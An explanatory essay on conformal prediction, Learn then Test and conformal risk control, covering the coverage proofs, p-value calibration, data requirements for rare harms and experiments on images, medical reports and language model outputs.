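# Angelopoulos and Bates's case for conformal prediction and risk control as safety guarantees

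## The argument for statistical guarantees and how conformal prediction provides one

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a proven error rate to a machine learning model's predictions. It returns a *prediction set*, which is a list of answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses in advance. For example, a model that reads skin photographs might return "eczema or psoriasis" instead of only "eczema". If a hospital chose 90%, at least nine in ten of these lists would include the right diagnosis, on average. The hospital doesn't need to understand how the model works, but it does need a *calibration set* of some hundreds or thousands of examples with known answers that the model never saw in training.

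Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. Anastasios Angelopoulos, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Stephen Bates, now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have since used it as the basis for a broader argument about how to deploy machine learning safely.

### Why opaque models need a guarantee

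In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) begin their argument by observing that people now routinely use black-box models in high-risk settings such as medical diagnostics. A black-box model, typically a neural network, is one whose inner computation is too complicated for anyone to check.

Such a model usually outputs some measure of confidence. A neural network that sorts images into classes ends with a "softmax" step, which turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. The number for each class looks like a probability, but nothing ensures that it is one. A network that has learned quirks of its training examples can assign 0.95 to answers that are right only 70% of the time. Bayesian neural networks have uncertainty built in, but Angelopoulos and Bates object that they rely on assumptions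 that are unverifiable, incorrect or both.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proposes leaving the model alone and wrapping a statistical procedure around it. The paper considers proving something about each model directly to be hopeless as a general policy, because engineers build new models faster than theorists can analyse them. Its example is an object detector from Facebook, which was in use at the time without any rigorous measure of its uncertainty. A proof that never refers to the inside of the model still holds when engineers replace the model, and the user only has to calibrate again.

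"Safe" has a fairly narrow meaning in this work. *Learn then Test* calls knowledge of when and how badly a model will fail "critical for safe deployment", and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) begin *Conformal Risk Control* with the aim of guaranteeing a trained model's performance to ensure its safe deployment. In both papers, as in the *Gentle Introduction*, the user chooses a kind of error and its highest acceptable rate, α (alpha), and the method gives a proven limit on that rate. The errors in the worked examples are parts of a polyp that a model leaves out of its outline, objects it mislabels in a photograph, and questions it answers wrongly. The word does not refer here to the larger dangers that some readers associate with AI safety.

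### Where the method came from

Vovk studied in Moscow under the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who interested him in finite sequences and what makes one look random. In a long row of 0s with a single 1, a very short computer program can pick out the 1, but a program that picks out any particular 0 has to specify its position. According to Angelopoulos and Bates's history, this measure of how much an element stands out later became the score at the centre of conformal prediction. They also point to related work from the 1940s by Samuel Wilks, Abraham Wald and John Tukey on tolerance regions, which cover a stated fraction of a population.

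The original procedure, now called full conformal prediction, refits the model once for every candidate answer, which takes a lot of computation for a small model and is infeasible for a large one. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman described *split* conformal prediction, which trains the model once and sets some data aside for calibration. Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" the following year. Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues later introduced the subject to many American statisticians, including Angelopoulos and Bates. The *Washington Post* used the method to estimate outstanding votes on the night of the 2020 presidential election.

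Angelopoulos and Bates credit the central theorem to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders. They and their co-authors added a practical manual, with code, for people who deploy models. Their larger contribution was to extend the guarantee from one kind of error, a prediction set that misses the true answer, to many others, such as the share of false labels in a list or the share of a tumour that a model overlooks.

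### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose someone has trained a model and has n labelled examples that were not used in training, (X₁, Y₁) to (Xₙ, Yₙ), where X is an input and Y is its true answer. Conformal prediction then has five steps.

1. Freeze the model. Nothing from here on changes it.
2. Choose a *score function* s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse answer y fits input x according to the model. For a classifier, the simplest choice is one minus the softmax output for class y.
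3. Compute the score of every calibration example with its true answer. These n numbers show how badly the model does on data it has not seen.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number". Call the threshold λ̂ ("lambda-hat", the hat marking a value computed from data).
5. For a new input x, return every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold: C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ λ̂}.

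If n = 500 and α = 0.1, the user accepts a miss in one case out of ten. Then (n+1)(1−α) = 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, which rounds up to 451, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. If that score is 0.95, the prediction set for a new photograph contains every class with a softmax output of at least 0.05, because the score is one minus the softmax output. If the model gives 0.70 to fox squirrel, 0.20 to grey squirrel, 0.06 to marmot and divides the remaining 0.04 among other classes, the set contains the three named classes. If it gives 0.98 to fox squirrel, the set contains only that class. The size of the set is therefore a rough indication of how uncertain the model is about the photograph.

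The procedure works the same way when the answer is a number. If a model f predicts a household's medical costs, for example, the score can be the size of the error, |y − f(x)|, and the prediction set is then the interval from f(x) − λ̂ to f(x) + λ̂.

### Why the coverage holds for any model

The probability that the set contains the true answer is its *coverage*. We can prove that coverage reaches 1−α by ranking the new example's score, computed with its true answer, together with the 500 calibration scores. We assume for the moment that no two scores are equal. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is at or below the threshold, meaning that it ranks among the lowest 451 of the 501 scores. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 501, so coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%.

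In general, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, the coverage is k/(n+1). Rounding up can only raise k, and by less than one, so

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1),

where (X, Y) is the new example. For n = 500 the coverage lies between 90% and 90.2%. The n+1 in step 4 matters. A user who simply took the 450th score, because 450 is 90% of 500, would get 450/501, or 89.8%, and fall just short.

This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A better model gives true answers lower scores, but it does so for the calibration examples and the new example alike, so the ranks stay equally likely. The argument doesn't depend on the distribution of the data either, which is why statisticians call the guarantee *distribution-free*. It is also a *finite-sample* guarantee because it holds at every n, not just in the limit as n grows.

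The rank argument needs one assumption, that the examples are *exchangeable*. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) explains informally that this means every order in which the observed values could have appeared is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. So do draws without replacement from a finite pool, such as patients picked at random from a hospital's records. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives an example that fits neither description. Two variables take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8each. The first variable carries information about the second, so they are not independent, but swapping them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Exchangeability is a weak condition by the standards of statistics, where methods often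 assume that the distribution is smooth or follows a particular formula, but it fails when the data in use differ from the calibration data.

Exchangeability is also why the calibration examples must not come from the training data. A model tends to fit its training examples better than new ones, so their scores are generally not exchangeable with a new example's score. In the extreme case, the model has memorised its training examples, every training score is zero, and a threshold computed from those scores would also be zero. A new example's score would nearly always be above that threshold.

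The theorem's upper limit on coverage requires that no scores are tied, but the lower limit holds even with ties. If a score function gave every answer the same score, the threshold would equal that score, so every possible answer would be included and coverage would be 100% whatever α was. Angelopoulos and Bates consider this harmless in practice because the user can break ties by adding a little random noise to the scores.

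The other case arises when α is smaller than 1/(n+1). Then k exceeds n, so no calibration score has rank k, and the procedure sets the threshold to infinity and returns every possible answer. With 500 examples, this happens for any α below about 0.2%. A user who will tolerate only one miss in a thousand needs at least 999 calibration examples before the method can exclude any answer, and one miss in a million would require 999,999. The supply of labelled data therefore limits the method's usefulness for rare, serious failures.

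### What the 90% averages over

The probability in the theorem is taken over both the random draw of the calibration set and the random draw of the new example. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee *marginal coverage*. If a thousand hospitals each collected their own 500 cases, computed their own threshold and then saw one new patient, about 900 of them would return a set containing the right diagnosis.

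A real hospital, however, calibrates once and applies the same threshold to every later patient, so its long-run coverage depends on which cases it happened to draw for calibration. If those 500 cases happened to be easy, the threshold is too low, and the hospital will miss more than 10% of diagnoses for as long as it uses it.

Vovk worked out how much coverage can vary with the luck of the calibration draw. If the examples are independent and the scores have no ties, the percentiles of the n calibration scores in the whole population of scores are n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The hospital's coverage is the k-th smallest of them, which by a standard result follows a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined to the range from 0 to 1. In the notation of Angelopoulos and Bates, the coverage with the calibration set held fixed follows Beta(n+1−l, l), where l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋,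 rounded down this time. For α = 0.1, the formula gives the following figures.

| Calibration examples (n) | Position of the threshold | Distribution of coverage | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91st | Beta(91, 10) | 0.901 | 0.030 |
| 500 | 451st | Beta(451, 50) | 0.900 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 901st | Beta(901, 100) | 0.900 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 9,001st | Beta(9001, 1000) | 0.900 | 0.003 |

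At n = 1,000, coverage typically lies between 0.88 and 0.92, so Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. The spread is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times the data. Whether a deviation of two percentage points is tolerable depends on the use. It probably is for α = 0.1, but a hospital that had promised a regulator no more than 10% misses would break that promise with about half of all calibration sets, though usually only slightly.

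Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (NeurIPS 2025) gives bounds on coverage for a fixed calibration set that hold even when there are ties. An earlier bound, also due to Vovk, is that coverage reaches at least 1−α−γ with probability at least 1−exp(−2nγ²), for any margin γ. At n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, this gives 90% confidence that coverage is above roughly 0.866. Duchi's sharper bound has a margin that scales with √(α(1−α)/n), which is smaller when α is small, and it raises the figure to about 0.876. The exact Beta calculation gives about 0.888. The general bounds are somewhat pessimistic, but with a thousand examples all three figures are within a few percentage points of the 90% target.

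Auditors of such a system can use the same arithmetic. Coverage measured on a finite test set also varies with the choice of test cases. With 1,000 examples for calibration and 1,000 for testing, the standard deviation of measured coverage is about 1.3 percentage points, so a reading of 88.5% would not be evidence of a fault. Angelopoulos and Bates advise reshuffling the pooled examples into calibration and test halves at least 100 times and checking whether the average coverage is near 1−α.

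Shafer and Vovk insist that 95% confidence describes the procedure before anyone has seen the data, and need not remain a fair betting probability for a particular set it produces, such as the set for one patient. Their clearest example is a problem with only two possible labels. A method that is right 95% of the time can sometimes return both labels, in which case the set is certainly right, and sometimes return neither, in which case it is certainly wrong.

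They had in mind a setting where the long-run reading is more secure than it is for the hospital. In the original "on-line" version, the user predicts a label, learns the true one, adds it to the record and predicts again. Successive errors are then independent, and the share of correct predictions settles at 95%. Split conformal prediction with a frozen calibration set loses this independence because all later predictions share one threshold, so an unlucky calibration draw affects every one of them. That seems a reasonable trade-off for training a large model only once, but it means the 95% figure describes the method better than it describes any one deployment.

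### The score function decides whether the sets are useful

The coverage guarantee holds for any score function, but the sets' other properties depend on which one the user picks. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates call this choice the most important decision in applying the method.

When a model predicts a number and the score is the plain error |y − f(x)|, every interval has the same width, even if some households' medical costs are far harder to predict than others'. Dividing the error by an estimate of how noisy the answer is for that input makes the intervals wider where the estimated noise is higher. A third option starts from a model that estimates a low and a high quantile of the answer, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The score is how far the answer falls outside that range, and it is negative for answers inside. Calibration then moves both ends outward by the same amount, or inward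 if the original range was wider than necessary. Angelopoulos and Bates tend to prefer this approach because it estimates the relevant quantity directly and usually works better in practice.

For classifiers, using one minus the true class's softmax output as the score produces the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often, even when overall coverage is 90%. An alternative called adaptive prediction sets ranks the classes from most to least likely and uses as the score the sum of the softmax outputs from the top class down through the true one. These sets are larger on average, but they grow more reliably on difficult inputs.

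Angelopoulos and Bates took a language model trained to rate the toxicity of online comments and calibrated it on comments known to be harmless, using the toxicity rating as the score. By the rank argument, a new harmless comment's score exceeds the threshold with probability at most α, which they set at 10%. The system flagged 70% of the toxic comments. The limit on false alarms would have held for any model, even one that had learned nothing, but no theorem guarantees the 70% detection rate, which was observed for this model on this dataset.

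Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even when the scores are random noise unrelated to the input, because the ranks are still equally likely. The method then returns a random selection of answers large enough to include the true one nine times in ten. With 1,000 possible classes, that is a list of about 900. They call such sets useless and leave it to the user to find a better score.

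## Learn then Test: limiting a chosen risk with high probability

Coverage counts every missed answer equally. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues consider a model that classifies MRI scans. They assign a loss of 100 if the patient has had a stroke and the prediction set leaves out "stroke", but only 0.1 if the scan is normal and the set leaves out "normal". A 90% coverage guarantee would allow the model to miss every stroke if strokes made up less than 10% of cases. Other tasks have several correct answers at once. For example, a model may name four of the six objects in a photograph and add one that isn't there.

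More generally, the user can define a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the output is on one example. The *risk* is the expected loss on new examples, and α becomes the highest risk the user will accept. Coverage is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

### Risk-controlling prediction sets and their limits

Bates and colleagues start from a family of prediction sets that grow with a single setting λ. They require a *monotone loss*, one that never rises as the set grows, and some λ large enough to bring the risk to zero. For each λ, the user computes an upper confidence bound, a number at least as large as the true risk with probability 1−δ. The simplest bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the average loss on the calibration set. This added term is 0.034 for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. The user then picks the smallest λ such that the bound is below α at that λ and at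 every larger one.

Monotonicity makes this choice safe. Let λ* be the value at which the true risk equals α. Risk falls as λ grows, so an unsafe choice must lie below λ*. If the choice is unsafe, the bound at λ* was also below α, even though the true risk there is α. The bound therefore failed at λ*, which happens with probability at most δ. Without monotonicity, unsafe values could lie anywhere, and a bound that holds at one point would no longer be enough.

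Many useful losses are not monotone. Suppose a model lists the objects in a photograph, including every label whose probability it puts above λ, and the loss is the share of listed labels that are false. If the model gives 0.9 to "cat", which is wrong, and 0.6 to "sofa", which is right, then λ = 0.5 yields a list that is half false. Raising λ to 0.7 is meant to be more cautious, but it removes "sofa" and leaves a list that is entirely false. λ is also restricted to a single number, whereas many systems have several thresholds to set.

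### What Learn then Test guarantees

*Learn then Test*, which the *Annals of Applied Statistics* published in 2025, removes both restrictions. Its guarantee has the same form as the one for risk-controlling prediction sets:

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R(λ̂) is the risk of the setting that calibration chose, and the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. If a thousand hospitals each calibrated with α = δ = 0.1, we would expect at least 900 of them to end up with a setting whose long-run risk is 10% or less. The other hundred or fewer would have had unlucky calibration sets.

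For a hospital that calibrates only once, this guarantee is more suitable than the coverage guarantee, because coverage is averaged over hospitals with lucky and unlucky calibration data. But the high-probability guarantee requires more data. The blog post *Three versions of risk-controlling prediction sets* (2023) reports a remark by Angelopoulos that the slack in the bounds behind such guarantees shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration examples, while the quantile behind the coverage guarantee is accurate to within about 1/n. The proof also requires the calibration examples to be independent, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

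The same post also objects that a limit on expected loss gives little information about individual cases. An average loss of 0.1 could mean a loss of 0.1 in every case, or a loss of 1 in a tenth of cases and none in the rest. The post argues for a guarantee that caps the loss in a stated share of cases, and shows that existing methods can provide it.

### Testing every setting

Learn then Test treats the choice of λ as a series of statistical tests.

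1. List the candidate settings, λ₁ to λ_N, before looking at the calibration data. Each may be one threshold or a combination of several.
2. For each setting, state the *null hypothesis* that its risk exceeds α. This is the claim that the data must refute.
3. Apply the setting to the calibration set, compute the average loss R̂, and turn it into a p-value.
4. Keep the settings whose p-values are small enough, after correcting for the number of tests.
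5. Use any setting that survives. If none does, abstain.

A *p-value* measures the evidence against the null hypothesis. When the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is 0.05 or less with probability at most 5%, 0.01 or less with probability at most 1%, and so on. A user who tests one setting and accepts it only if p ≤ δ will therefore accept an unsafe setting with probability at most δ.

For losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which comes from the earlier work on prediction sets:

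p = min( exp{−n·h₁(min(R̂, α), α)}, e·P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉) ),

h₁(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1−a)·ln((1−a)/(1−b)).

The function h₁ measures how far the observed risk lies below α, and the first term (Hoeffding's) shrinks exponentially as this gap or the sample grows. In the second term (Bentkus's), Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n independent trials, each with error probability α. The term is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were α, multiplied by e ≈ 2.718 to allow for losses between 0 and 1. Both terms are valid, so the user can take the smaller.

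With n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.1, the formula gives the following results.

| Observed risk | Hoeffding term | Bentkus term | Single test (p ≤ 0.1) | Bonferroni, 100 settings (p ≤ 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.43 | fails | fails |
| 0.08 | 0.094 | 0.048 | passes | fails |
| 0.06 | 0.00004 | 0.00001 | passes | passes |

An observed risk of 0.09 is below the limit but too close to it to rule out chance. In a single test, the highest observed risk that passes is 0.082. The simple bound with the 0.034 margin would have required an observed risk below 0.066, so the sharper formula is worth using. It can still be loose when losses are fractions that vary little between examples. For bounded losses, Bates and colleagues recommend a different bound by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, which adapts to the variance.

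The table includes the last column because a user rarely tests only one setting. If 100 settings were all unsafe and their tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass at the 0.1 level would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of tests, so each setting must reach p ≤ 0.1/100 = 0.001. The chances of the separate false passes then add up to at most 0.1, whether or not the tests are independent. In this example, the highest observed risk that passes falls from 0.082 to 0.068.

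*Fixed sequence testing* avoids this penalty. The user orders the settings before seeing the calibration data, usually starting with the most cautious. The user then tests each in turn at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. An unsafe setting can be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which has probability at most δ. This bound doesn't depend on the number of settings, so an observed risk of 0.08 would pass here if everything before it had passed. But a badly chosen order can end the search at the first step. The user can also start from several points in the order, dividing δ among them.

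Fixed sequence testing also doesn't require a monotone loss. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), which applies the procedure to 200 thresholds for language model outputs, notes that monotonicity affects only how the result is interpreted and how many safe settings the scan finds. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) has since extended the weaker guarantee, which holds on average, to losses that are not monotone.

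The user can reuse the calibration data to choose among the surviving settings, for example by taking the one that gives the longest lists or the fewest abstentions. Statisticians usually warn against choosing a setting and judging it on the same data, but the correction allows it here. With probability at least 1−δ, *all* the surviving settings are safe at once, so no way of choosing among them can produce an unsafe one. The guarantee does not cover list length or the number of abstentions.

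One calibration can limit several risks. The null hypothesis for a setting becomes "at least one of the risks exceeds its limit", and its p-value is the largest of the separate p-values. If any risk exceeds its limit, its p-value is rarely small, so the largest is rarely small either. Adding a risk therefore requires no further correction, although fewer settings will pass.

The procedure may have to abstain. If a third of the labels a model proposes are false at every threshold, no calibration can bring that share down to 10%. Prediction sets can always meet a coverage target by including every answer, but a limit on false labels generally has no equivalent fallback.

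### The experiments on images

Angelopoulos and colleagues first limited false labels on MS COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 classes of object. They used 4,000 photographs for calibration and 1,000 for testing, set α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, and repeated the experiment over 100 random splits. Every version of the method controlled the risk. Fixed sequence testing was almost exactly at the limit, so it was only slightly conservative. Its gain over Bonferroni was modest. In a second run with α = 0.5, its median list had six labels, compared with five for Bonferroni.

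They also tried a more traditional approach from learning theory, a single bound that holds for all values of λ at once. It did worse than Bonferroni, and they found it very conservative until the calibration set reached about 100,000 examples.

The second experiment concerned *selective classification*, in which a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. It used 5,000 calibration images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and set α = 0.15, so that at most 15% of answers should be wrong. This error rate is awkward to control because its denominator, the number of images answered, changes with the threshold. One solution is to count each abstention as a loss of α. The average loss over all images is then at most α exactly when the error rate among the answered images is at most α, so the ordinary test applies. For example, a model that answered 80% of the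 images could be wrong on at most 12% of all images.

The same approach can be used to decide which questions a language model should answer. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), Learn then Test with 20 candidate thresholds retained more answers than the paper's new method in 51 of 60 comparisons.

A third experiment combined two risks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The system had to flag images unlike its training data and return a prediction set for the rest. Calibration used 8,000 images, with limits of 5% on familiar images wrongly flagged and 1% on prediction sets that missed the true class. The calibrated system correctly flagged more than 99% of images from ImageNet, a different collection. As with the toxic comments, no theorem guarantees this detection rate, because the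 calibration set contained no such images.

This experiment also shows that the candidate settings need to be chosen with some care. All the unfamiliarity scores lay between 0.890 and 0.899, so a grid of 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds from 0 to 1 would have had only about nine in that range. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores by hand. A poor grid wouldn't have invalidated the guarantee, but it could have left few good settings to choose from.

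The most ambitious test used Facebook's object detector, which finds the objects in a photograph, outlines each one and classifies it. Three thresholds determined which detections to keep, where to draw the outlines and how many classes to list for each object, giving 6,250 combinations. Over 1,000 random splits of 5,000 photographs, 3,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing, the method limited three risks together with δ = 0.1:

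- the share of real objects that the detector missed or misclassified (α = 0.5);
- the average shortfall in overlap between predicted and true outlines, where the overlap is their shared area divided by their combined area (α = 0.5);
- the share of detections whose list of classes omitted the right one (α = 0.25).

All three risks stayed within their limits, but the limits are loose. A detector could miss half of the objects in front of it and still meet its limit, which would be unacceptable in a self-driving car. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the levels "quite stringent in this context" because a detection that matches no real object counts as an error. That is a fair defence of the limits on outlines and class lists, but not of the limit on missed objects, because false detections don't change that risk. The measured results for missed objects and outlines were better than required,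 but only the limits are guaranteed.

### Deciding when a language model has given enough answers

A language model can produce an unlimited number of texts, so nobody can score them all and keep those below a threshold. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) calibrate the sampling process instead. Their system draws one answer at a time from the model and rejects it if it is too similar to one already kept or if its estimated quality is too low. The system stops when its confidence in the whole set is high enough, or after 20 draws. They use Learn then Test to choose the thresholds for similarity, quality and confidence together.

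To see how the stopping rule works, suppose each draw were independently acceptable with probability 0.3. The chance that k draws all failed would then be 0.7ᵏ, which falls below 10% at seven draws. Real success rates are unknown and differ between prompts, so the system stops when a confidence score is high enough. The score could be, for example, the sum of the likelihoods that the model assigns to the answers kept. Calibration determines how high it must be.

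The loss is 1 if the set contains no acceptable answer and 0 otherwise. Because the loss has only two values, Quach and colleagues can use the exact binomial probability as the p-value, without the factor e. For 80 failures in 1,000 and a limit of 10%, the p-value is 0.018 instead of 0.048. They use part of the calibration data to find and order promising combinations of thresholds, then run fixed sequence testing on the rest of the data. From the combinations that pass, they choose the one that best balances small sets and few unnecessary draws.

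They tested the system on three tasks, with δ = 0.05 and 100 random trials for each. In every trial, they used 10% of the data to order the combinations, 20% to test them and 70% to measure the results.

| Task | Model | What counts as acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | An image encoder with GPT-2 small | An automatic labeller finds the same 14 labels as in the radiologist's report |
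| News summaries | T5-XL | Word overlap score of at least 0.35 with a human summary |
| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | Exact match with a reference answer |

The average failure rate often matched the limit and never exceeded it. On the trivia questions, the sets were on average, across the limits tested, less than half the size of those from a baseline that drew a fixed number of answers. On the two tasks with longer texts, the baseline's sets were about as small. The models are weak by current standards, and a stronger one would probably give smaller sets.

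The method guarantees, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, that at least a fraction 1−ε of new prompts will receive a set containing *at least one* acceptable answer, where ε plays the role of α. It doesn't tell the user which answer is acceptable. For one news story about boat wreckage off Oregon, the system kept eight summaries from 19 draws, and only the last was acceptable. The user also can't choose just any ε. If the model fails to produce an acceptable answer in 20 draws for a quarter of prompts, no setting can achieve ε = 0.1, and the method abstains.

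"Acceptable" also means acceptable to the automatic check. In one X-ray example, the system stopped after a third report that correctly mentioned scarring but placed it in the wrong lung. The check passed the report because its 14 labels don't distinguish left from right. Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the check is stricter than the user's real standard. Exact matching on trivia is probably stricter, since it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. A check that ignores the side of the body is too lenient, so the theorem limits only the rate of errors the check detects, which can be lower than the real error rate.

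A separate calibration covers individual sentences. The system highlights those with high enough confidence scores. With probability at least 1−δ, for at least a chosen fraction of prompts, all the highlighted sentences will be correct. Both guarantees hold together with probability at least 1−2δ, or 90% in these experiments. On a difficult X-ray of an enlarged heart, the system returned five reports, none of them acceptable, and highlighted nothing. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead limits the expected loss of a single sampled answer, averaged over calibration sets.

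## Conformal Risk Control: limiting the expected loss

A limit on the expected loss, averaged over calibration sets, is a weaker guarantee than the one Learn then Test provides, but it needs a much smaller safety margin. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues obtain such a limit for any monotone loss by an argument close to the rank argument behind conformal prediction. The guarantee is

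E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α,

where L(λ̂) is the loss on the next example at the chosen setting λ̂. E stands for the average over the random draw of both the calibration set and the next example.

### The rule and its proof

The method requires a monotone loss that never exceeds some number B. It also requires a most cautious setting at which the loss on every example is at most α. In tumour outlining, for instance, the most cautious setting marks the whole image as tumour and so misses nothing. The user computes the average loss R̂(λ) on the n calibration examples and chooses the least cautious λ for which

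n/(n+1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The left side is the average loss over n+1 examples if the next one has the largest possible loss. With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and B = 1, the condition becomes R̂(λ) ≤ 0.0991, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point below α. If no setting meets the condition, the user takes the most cautious one.

The proof of the guarantee uses a hypothetical person who also knows the next example's loss at every setting. This person picks λ′, the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n+1 examples is at most α.

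1. The real choice λ̂ is at least as cautious as λ′. The next example's loss cannot exceed B, so any setting that passes the user's rule also passes the test on all n+1 examples.
2. The next example's loss at λ̂ is therefore no larger than its loss at λ′. This step needs monotonicity.
3. The next example's expected loss at λ′ is at most α. This step needs exchangeability. Reordering the n+1 examples doesn't change λ′, so the next example is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss is their average, which is at most α by the choice of λ′.

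The proof doesn't require the examples to be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1) if the examples are independent, the losses are never negative, and the losses don't tend to jump at any particular setting. In the example above, the expected loss would then lie between 0.098 and 0.1.

If the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. It requires (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where n is the number of calibration examples. With n = 500 and α = 0.1, it allows 49 misses, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score, the same as in conformal prediction.

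### The four experiments

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, with 1,000 random splits of the data for each. The first used a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels that the outline missed. The second was the MS COCO task of listing the objects in a photograph, but here the loss was the share of real objects that the list left out.

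In the third task, an ImageNet classifier could answer with a broader category when it was unsure of the exact class. The loss was the distance between its answer and the true class's branch in a tree of categories, divided by the tree's depth of 14. A limit of 0.05 allows an average error of up to 0.7 steps. The fourth task was to answer questions from the Natural Questions collection with a set of phrases extracted from Wikipedia. The loss was one minus the highest word-overlap score between any phrase in the set and any reference answer.

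| Task | Calibration examples | Test examples | Limit α | Mean risk | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp outlines | 1,000 | 781 | 0.1 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| Objects in photographs | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| Image categories | 30,000 | 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
| Question answering | 2,500 | 1,110 | 0.3 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

All four means are just below their limits, as the theory predicts. The question-answering limit is loose. Angelopoulos and colleagues chose it by experiment because answers at that level were typically close to correct.

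### Average and high-probability guarantees

The standard deviations in the table are much larger than the gaps between the means and the limits. If the measured risks follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, between 45% and 49% of the splits exceeded the limit in each experiment. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns only the mean.

Part of the spread comes from the finite test sets. For the polyps, the calibration draw contributes a standard deviation of about 0.0075, by a rough calculation. About four hospitals in ten would then have a long-run risk above 0.1, and one in ten would be above roughly 0.108. With Learn then Test at δ = 0.1, no more than one hospital in ten could be above 0.1. With 1,000 examples, this requires an observed risk of at most 0.082 in a single test, compared with 0.0991 for conformal risk control. Meeting the stricter limit would require larger outlines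 that include more healthy tissue.

The high-probability guarantee suits a single hospital better, but a company that calibrates separately for hundreds of hospitals might care more about the average, since lucky and unlucky calibration sets balance out. An unlucky draw has a larger effect when the calibration set is small. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that coverage can then fall far below the promised average in a considerable proportion of cases, which matters most in safety-critical uses that depend on one model.

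The choice between conformal risk control and Learn then Test also depends on the number of settings to adjust. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries, uses conformal risk control to set the single threshold of its hallucination check. Its omission check has two settings to adjust together, so it uses Learn then Test with fixed sequence testing.

Like Learn then Test, the method limits an average, which can hide a few very bad cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to limit the share of cases whose loss exceeds a cap, such as missing half the polyp. They replace the loss with one that equals 1 above the cap and 0 otherwise, then apply the same rule. They left open whether the method could limit conditional value at risk, which is the average loss among the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to this measure, but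 still only for monotone losses and exchangeable data.

### How much data rare harms require

The margin B/(n+1) is negligible when α is 10%, but not when α is very small. Even if the observed loss is zero, a setting can pass only if n ≥ B/α − 1. *ReCIRC* (2026), a refinement of the method, states this condition explicitly. More severe losses also require more examples. In the MRI example, missing a stroke has a loss of 100, so B = 100, and even a limit of 0.1 on the expected loss requires at least 999 examples.

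For Learn then Test, the p-value that Angelopoulos and colleagues use reduces to (1−α)ⁿ when there are no failures, which is the probability that n independent examples would all succeed if the true failure rate were α. The user needs (1−α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or roughly n ≥ 2.3/α for δ = 0.1. With a 0-or-1 loss and no observed failures, the minimum numbers of examples are as follows.

| Highest acceptable failure rate (α) | Conformal risk control | Learn then Test (δ = 0.1) |
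|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 22 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,302 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 2,302,584 |

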